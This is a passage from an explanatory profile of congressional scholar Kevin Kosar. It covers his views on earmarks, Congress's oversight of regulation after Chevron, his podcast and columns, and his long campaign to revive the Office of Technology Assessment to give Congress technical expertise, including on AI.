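Kosar is also wary of relying on electoral reform alone. His 2026 essay responds to Wallace Jefferson, a former chief justice of Texas, who proposed a larger House and districts that each elect several members by ranked voting. Kosar calculated that returning to the 1910 ratio of people to representatives would take 1,614 House members, and he doubted that voters who dislike Congress would pay for them. A plan to add 150 seats would still leave about 581,000 people per member. He thought Jefferson's ideas deserved serious consideration, but asked how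 a House with several parties would choose a Speaker or bargain with the Senate. He urged readers to also press Congress to improve its staff, technology and procedures, which it can do under its existing powers.

### Earmarks

Kosar joined the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) as a resident scholar and was a senior fellow by December 2022. One of his first studies there, *Restoring the Power of the Purse*, dealt with what motivates legislators and argued for bringing back earmarks, the sums that legislators direct to named local projects in spending bills. He published it in February 2021 with Zachary Courser of Claremont McKenna College.

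House Republicans had banned earmarks in 2011, and the Senate followed. They had a bad reputation by then. A 2005 transport bill contained more than 6,300 earmarks, according to Reason's *Bringing Earmarks Back Won't Fix Congress*. The best-known earmark was $220 million for a bridge to an Alaskan island with 50 residents. Citizens Against Government Waste's *All about earmarks* (2022) puts total earmark spending at a record $29 billion in 2006 and notes that several members of Congress went to jail.

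Courser and Kosar argued that the earmark ban had failed. Summarizing the study in *Reviving earmarks the right way*, they wrote that the ban had not reduced discretionary spending, the part of the budget Congress sets each year, but had given agencies more say over where the money went. Legislators still pursued local projects by lobbying agencies directly, a practice called lettermarking, which left the public with less information. Courser and Kosar also said the ban had made Congress more polarized and coalitions harder to build. With earmarks, a member whose town gets a new water plant in a bill has a reason to vote for it, whichever party wrote it.

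The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the change. In *Return of the Swamp*, Dickerson (2021) wrote that members should make laws that benefit the whole country and stop "making deals at the expense of taxpayers." A column in The New American responded more directly to Courser and Kosar. It accepted that the ban had moved spending decisions to the executive and that earmark supporters had a constitutional point, but questioned whether Congress should be paying for things like highway exit ramps at all. The study doesn't settle that question because its argument is about who should choose the projects.

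On 26 February 2021 Rosa DeLauro, the Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, announced the end of the earmark ban. The study could have played only a small part in that decision, because the modernization committee had already recommended bringing earmarks back and the House majority leader had backed the idea the previous November. But the new rules matched much of what Courser and Kosar wanted. Members had to publish their requests and certify that their families had no financial stake in them. Companies could not receive earmarks, and GAO would audit a sample. Each House member could make up to ten requests, and earmarks could take up no more than 1 percent of discretionary spending.

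In *Reforming and restructuring earmarks*, a set of slides on the first year, Courser found that the committees approved about $4.2 billion for House projects and $5.7 billion for Senate ones, well within the limit. The House divided the money fairly evenly. Its Appropriations Committee members made up 16 percent of participants and got 16 percent of the funds. In the Senate, 24 committee members got 58.5 percent, and the other 40 participants shared the rest. Almost every Democrat in Congress asked for earmarks, compared with 57 percent of House Republicans and 32 percent of Senate Republicans.

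The restored earmark system has survived changes of party control. House Republicans kept it but tightened its rules, and the headline of Kosar's February 2026 column in the Washington Examiner reported that President Trump had signed a spending bill with $6.5 billion in earmarks. The promised cooperation is less evident. After earmarks returned, House Republicans removed their own Speaker in 2023. RealClearPennsylvania's *Earmarks Are Fixing Congress* (2026) credits earmarks with making the budget process work again, but in September 2026 Kosar said that Congress had made no substantial progress on that year's twelve spending bills. Earmarks may still have helped a little, since many other things divide the parties.

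### Regulation after *Chevron*

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. In *The Demise of Chevron Deference Invites Congress to Revamp its Role*, his statement to the House Administration Committee on 23 July 2024, Kosar called two reactions to the ruling overstated: some conservatives' hope that it would finish off the administrative state, and some liberals' fear for the safety of planes and trains. The Court had changed how judges review agency decisions, but it had not abolished any agency or stopped Congress from delegating power.

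He told the committee that Congress could now either let this "modest chunk of legislative power" pass from agencies to judges or take it back. Taking it back would mean tracking rules from proposal to enforcement, and agencies finish between 3,000 and 5,800 rules a year. As an example, Kosar described a 27-page proposal from 2022 on pharmacy data standards. To check its estimated cost of $386.3 million, an aide would need to know several federal health programmes, the underlying statute and how to test the agency's arithmetic. Kosar again recommended the regulation office he had proposed with Wallach.

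In a footnote to the statement, Kosar wrote that vague wording mattered less than the number of laws and agencies. On that view, a popular response to the ruling, that Congress should write more precise laws, would leave most of the oversight work still to do.

The witnesses disagreed about the ruling but agreed that Congress needed more expertise. Josh Chafetz, a Georgetown law professor critical of the Court, said Congress would have to build institutions like those inside the agencies if judges insisted on more detailed laws. Kosar replied "I just can't" when Bryan Steil, the committee's Republican chairman, asked for ways to add capacity without adding staff.

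Roll Call also reported that some populist thinkers say cost-benefit analysis presents a political judgement as neutral arithmetic, because the result depends on what analysts decide to count. Kosar described the proposed office as a "disinterested check" on agencies' self-interested analyses. Independence from the agencies would remove one source of bias, but the office's staff would still have to decide how much a cleaner river or a lost job is worth.

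### The podcast and the columns

At AEI Kosar edits the website UnderstandingCongress.org and hosts a monthly podcast, *Understanding Congress*, which he often uses to share academic research with people outside universities. In a 2025 episode Rob Oldham discussed studies showing that Congress gets much more coverage for its conflicts than for its successes. In September 2026 Kosar devoted an episode, *Are We Being Too Hard on Congress*, to a new book by Princeton political scientist Frances Lee. Lee argues that Congress still represents the public, makes laws and oversees the executive. Its members come from a wider range of places and backgrounds than federal judges or the president's cabinet.

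Kosar also writes about once a month for the Washington Examiner, usually on a current dispute in Congress. In 2025 many of these columns covered threats to Congress's control of money and its own institutions. According to the headline of a July column, spending cuts Congress had just passed "may make for bigger budgeting troubles." In September he covered President Trump's attempt to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid through a pocket rescission, a request sent so late in the budget year that the money expires before Congress has to act. He also wrote about the clash between Trump and Congress over who controls the Library of Congress. That dispute affects CRS, which Kosar has long wanted to move out of the Library.

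Kosar's assessment of Congress's performance varies from piece to piece. In a January 2026 essay for Public Discourse, he complained that Congress had given up its authority, leaving courts to settle questions about immigration and even ocean fishing. A month later, in *Congress Remains the Heart of Our Constitutional System*, he wrote that Congress "does get things done." In his June column he said it was struggling, and the August headline was "Maybe Americans Are Too Hard on Congress." In the September podcast he counted 25 substantive laws so far that year and said Congress had not been "especially productive." These views can be consistent, since a legislature may pass useful bills that few people notice while avoiding the biggest issues.

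Kosar's example of a Congress that got things done, the one that sat in 2023 and 2024, was an odd choice. *America's Governance Crisis* (Cohen, 2026) reports that it had passed fewer laws by mid-September of its second year than any other modern Congress. The next Congress had passed the second-fewest by that point, 108. These totals don't prove Kosar wrong, because they don't measure how much each law matters. But the columnist Michael A. Cohen blames the Republican Party, which he says isn't interested in governing and won't change until it loses winnable elections. If he is right, better-staffed committees would make little difference until then.

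## What does he say Congress needs in order to govern technology and AI?

On technology, Kosar has mainly asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised it on science and technology from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. He has argued for this since 2018, and he sees Congress's difficulties with AI as another example of a long-standing problem.

### How OTA worked

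OTA grew out of worries in the House science committee. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who later chaired that committee, recalled at a House hearing that one of its subcommittees began studying the risks of new technologies in the mid-1960s. The 1972 law required OTA to give Congress early warning of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

A committee could request a study through its chair, its senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's director and board could also start one. The board, made up of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties, chose the director. The staff relied heavily on outside experts. For a 1990 report on cheaper spacecraft, for example, they drew on researchers at NASA, George Mason University and the aerospace company Rockwell. The reports set out the evidence and the pros and cons of different policies but did not recommend one.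 *Bring in the Nerds* (Graves and Kosar, 2018) puts OTA's output at nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other products.

Republicans won Congress in 1994 on a promise to cut spending, including spending on Congress. OTA then had a budget of $22 million and 140 employees (Kosar's later figure is 120). It was the smallest of the support agencies, and Congress could close it without disrupting its daily work. Some conservatives also distrusted it. In 1984 OTA had published a critical paper on space-based missile defence, part of the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" programme. Graves and Kosar note that the weapons were beyond the technology of the time, but the paper still damaged OTA's standing with Republicans.

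### *Bring in the Nerds*

Kosar wrote the paper, which came out in January 2018, with Zach Graves, who directed technology policy at R Street at the time. Its title comes from a 2011 complaint by Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, that a House committee was about to "reconfigure the internet" without "bringing in the nerds."

The committee was working on the Stop Online Piracy Act, the first of the paper's three cases. A former Homeland Security official warned that the bill would undermine DNSSEC, a security standard for the internet's address system. The second case is encryption. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein proposed a law in 2016 to help police get at encrypted data, and security experts called the proposal technically illiterate. The third is driverless cars, which Nevada's 2011 law defined so loosely that the definition covered ordinary cruise control. Graves and Kosar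 feared that a strange accident, such as a car swerving around a shopping cart and hitting a stroller, could push legislators to ban a technology that was safer overall.

These cases are good evidence that legislators write clumsy technology bills, but weaker evidence that Congress needs OTA to stop them, because both federal bills failed without it. Public protest and White House opposition defeated the piracy bill, and industry and civil society groups attacked the encryption proposal. All three are also examples of legislators trying to regulate too much, whereas an expert office might just as easily find that Congress had regulated too little.

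Graves and Kosar knew this possibility worried conservatives and called it a more serious charge than most. They answered that OTA could advise but not write rules, and that good analysis would calm the panics that lead to bad laws. They accepted that it would sometimes help Congress reach conclusions that free-market scholars disliked.

They compared OTA's last budget, about $35 million in 2017 dollars, with GAO's $555 million. They also credited OTA with helping to save $368 million on computer purchases at the Social Security Administration, enough to cover its final budget for more than sixteen years. An adviser rarely deserves all the credit for such a saving, but even a small share would have funded OTA for several years.

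Critics also said Congress already had enough experts. When the House Appropriations Committee defunded OTA, it suggested that CRS, GAO, universities or the National Academies of Sciences could take over any work worth keeping. Graves and Kosar replied that GAO staff are mainly auditors and that CRS has few scientists, who are too busy for long studies. The National Academies produce similar reports, but they depend on contracts with executive agencies, and little of their work comes from Congress.

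They spent the most effort on the charge of bias, conceding that OTA had earned some of the early criticism. But John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, dismissed 15 percent of the staff and kept OTA out of political fights. OTA later won conservative supporters such as Senators Orrin Hatch and Chuck Grassley. In 1995, 48 House Republicans defied their leaders and voted for a plan to save its functions by moving them to CRS.

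Graves and Kosar also pointed out that Congress had never repealed the 1972 law, so it could bring OTA back just by funding it in a spending bill. This is the paper's most practical point, but it conflicts with another of its proposals. Under the law, the majority party's leaders pick all twelve board members, including those from the minority. Graves and Kosar wanted minority leaders to choose their own members, which would require Congress to amend the law as well as fund OTA.

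### A faster OTA, and its critics

By June 2019 Kosar was less attached to OTA's old design. He wrote the lead essay for *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap* (2019), an online debate in the libertarian Cato Institute's Cato Unbound. OTA had put most of its energy into long studies, and Kosar thought a new office might do better to spend more time on quick advice. Its modest staff of scientists and technologists could call on a network of experts around the world, a bit like a wiki. If an intelligence agency claimed that a hostile country was turning a new biotoxin into a weapon, the office could brief legislators while the question was still urgent.

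The year before, Graves and Kosar had described what outsiders tell Congress as "inevitably biased," and quick advice leaves less time to correct for that bias. A fast OTA could also end up like the CRS that Kosar left, with little time for long studies.

William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, replied in Cato Unbound that OTA's neutrality had contributed to its closure. OTA won respect from both parties by refusing to endorse proposals. That left it with few enemies but also no group of legislators who would defend it against cuts. If it had taken sides, one party might have protected it, but it would have lost its reputation for fairness. Rinehart thought a new office would face the same choice in a more partisan Congress. He also argued that Congress created OTA partly to gain power against the White House, and he saw little demand for that in 2019. He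 preferred to expand GAO's technology work and reduce turnover among congressional staff.

Kosar answered that OTA closed because Republicans saw it as a Democratic project. Its first director was a former Democratic congressman, and Senator Ted Kennedy seemed too involved in running it. Democrats had dominated Congress for decades and could get away with this. Neither party now holds both chambers for long, Kosar wrote, so the people running a new OTA would know that favouring one side could get it closed again.

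His paper with Graves fits Rinehart's explanation better. They write that OTA had repaired its reputation by the 1980s and was an easy target because members could manage without it. Kosar accepted Rinehart's advice that a new office should find more allies and take part in Congress's daily work. His plan for quick advice would help, since members are less likely to close an office they consult every week.

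He was less keen on Rinehart's alternatives. He wrote that GAO's culture is closer to an accounting firm's than a think tank's, and he doubted that the agency could answer quickly. Committee aides tend not to stay long, and their bosses expect them to support the party's agenda.

The sharpest criticism came from Betsy Wright Hawkings, a former House chief of staff who had recently run the governance programme at the Democracy Fund, one of Kosar's funders. In Cato Unbound's *Congressional Tech Knowledge Must Start at Home* (2019), she wrote that most ordinary members did not know OTA existed. She recalled that in OTA's day the House had an internal computer network with no internet access or outside email. She wanted a new technology office to help members communicate with constituents instead of publishing research.

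Hawkings acknowledged that running the House network was never OTA's job, so the network's failings are little evidence of the quality of OTA's advice. Her memory that few members used OTA is more damaging, although OTA worked mainly for committees. Kosar agreed that a new office could advise Congress on its own equipment. He thought the office would provoke a backlash if it tried to push members to change their systems, and he wanted administrative offices to keep that work.

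Berin Szóka, the founder of the think tank TechFreedom, mostly agreed with Kosar but thought he was asking for too little. Congress was then considering $6 million to restart OTA. Szóka pointed out that the two agencies he followed most closely, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had a combined budget 127 times larger. Fewer than ten people worked for the subcommittees that oversaw each one. His priority was to pay experienced committee and office staff enough to keep them. Kosar asked whether Congress could ever keep technologists when private firms pay so much more.

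In a second essay, Rinehart questioned whether members were as ignorant as Kosar supposed. News coverage of Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before Congress focused on confused questions, but senators also asked hard ones about competition and the sale of data. When Google's chief executive testified, Republicans spent much of the hearing on whether its search results were biased against conservatives. Reporters took this as a failure to understand search engines, but Rinehart thought the members cared about their public image, because congressional offices now put so much effort into communications. He thought more expertise would not change that, and he expected a new OTA to make "at best a marginal change." Kosar had already said that reviving OTA would not transform the government.

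### What Congress did instead

Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, tried to restore OTA's funding in 2016 and 2017. His 2017 amendment, for $2.5 million, lost by 45 votes. Most Democrats voted for these proposals and most Republicans voted against them, but the Republican chairmen of the House science and homeland security committees supported the 2017 amendment. Kosar estimated that the $6 million proposed in 2019 would have paid for a few dozen staff at most. That proposal did not bring OTA back either.

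In spring 2018, Congress chose to build on an existing agency by ordering GAO to hire more people for science and technology studies. It also asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonpartisan research body, to examine Congress's technical expertise and consider whether to revive OTA. The academy's 2019 report recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small science advisory office instead of fully reviving OTA.

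GAO had done a few technology assessments a year since the early 2000s. In 2019 it set up a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Graves now works, told a House subcommittee that the team was meant to fill gaps in Congress's technical knowledge. The team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, nearly as many as OTA had when it closed.

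This growth weakens Kosar's case somewhat, since Congress now has many more technical staff than when he and Graves wrote. But congressional aides still want more help. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the team's growth a positive step in 2023. It also reported that 81 percent of senior staff considered access to experts very important, while only 24 percent were very satisfied with it.

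### AI

Kosar's fullest comments on AI are in *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, published in June 2026 by the AI news outlet Transformer. He told the outlet that Congress's trouble with AI belongs to "a very long-term story" about making a legislature of amateurs more professional. He did not mean "amateurs" as an insult, since voters are supposed to send people from many walks of life to Congress. He wants Congress to have an adviser who can help members see "what they're not being told."

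He called the GAO team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. The *Transformer* article lists its own ways to close the gap, including a new OTA, a bigger GAO team, more money for committees and a regulation office. Kosar has proposed several of these elsewhere. He stressed that Congress can make its support agencies whatever size it likes, but he thinks it holds back because voters believe it already has too many staff.

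Some technologists now work temporarily in members' offices through fellowships. Private donors, and sometimes technology companies, pay for many of the fellowships. Kosar sees them as broadly positive, especially when the fellows stay in government. But he asked why Congress should depend on the industry for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself."

Pay is one answer, as Kosar's question to Szóka implied. AI companies offer salaries and stock that Congress cannot match. Kosar accepts that a congressional office would not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but says it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator. Such staff could probably explain a bill or catch a lobbyist's misleading claim, but they might not know enough to judge a company's account of its newest model. Graves estimates that an equivalent of OTA would also need about $100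 million, more than double the $45 million in today's money that Transformer gives as OTA's final budget.

Germany never closed its equivalent of OTA, and it had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. This is some evidence that a permanent office can keep up with new technology. It answers the common complaint that technology assessments take too long, though it does not show that legislators used the study.

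Kosar has also discussed the technology Congress itself uses, which was Hawkings's main concern in 2019. On AEI Podcasts' *Understanding Congress* in April 2026, he recalled that his old agency handed out BlackBerries when the rest of the country had iPhones. His guest was Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that has proposed a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office. Wilson had presented the idea to House appropriators the month before, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). In his introduction to the episode, Kosar presents the office as one possible solution but does not endorse it.

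AI has revived interest in OTA on the left too. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, shares Kosar's worry about lobbyists and notes that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. But Moran blames OTA's closure on a conservative movement hostile to independent expertise. That argument is unlikely to persuade Republicans. Years earlier, Graves had worried that OTA's mostly Democratic supporters would politicize it.

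In late October 2026, Takano, three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Obernolte also helped write a draft law of nearly 270 pages on the most advanced AI models, the kind of bill such an office could advise on. The Federation of American Scientists supports the plan, but the title of its analysis, *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), echoes Rinehart's warning. The federation predicts that members will keep coming back if the office does its job well. OTA's history gives some reason to doubt this, since OTA did good work and still lost its funding.

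Kosar has taken no known public position on the dangers of advanced AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He has commented on who should advise Congress, but not on what they should advise. In *A Bloated Executive and a Starved Congress Is a Bad Combination*, a May 2026 interview with Andy Craig, he regretted the loss of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but did not mention AI. Others at AEI write about AI policy. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of the most advanced models.

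Kosar has come closest to stating a view in the 2018 paper, where he and Graves warned against regulating new technology out of fear and saw no compelling evidence that robots cause mass unemployment. They wrote it nearly five years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks about AI now.
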